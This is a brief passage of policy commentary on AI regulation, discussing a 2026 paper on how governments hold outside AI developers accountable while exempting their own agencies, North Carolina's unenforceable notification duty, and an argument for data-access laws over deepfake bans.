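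*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) cites the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report, in which acting early can entrench a remedy that doesn't work and acting late leaves people exposed. The paper also finds that governments treat outsiders differently from themselves. In the state documents it covers, enforcement provisions address offenders, creators and developers. North Carolina's agencies must notify people affected by the state's own AI, but those people have no right to enforce that duty, and AI-specific procedures for challenging a decision are still only advisory. Legislators who blame AI companies for a harm can avoid asking whether their own agencies would catch the mistake.

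Calvet-Bademunt, like Orben and Matias, complains that researchers can't get the data they need. A law requiring companies to share it would be far less of a burden than a ban on deepfakes, and it wouldn't restrict anyone's speech about a candidate.
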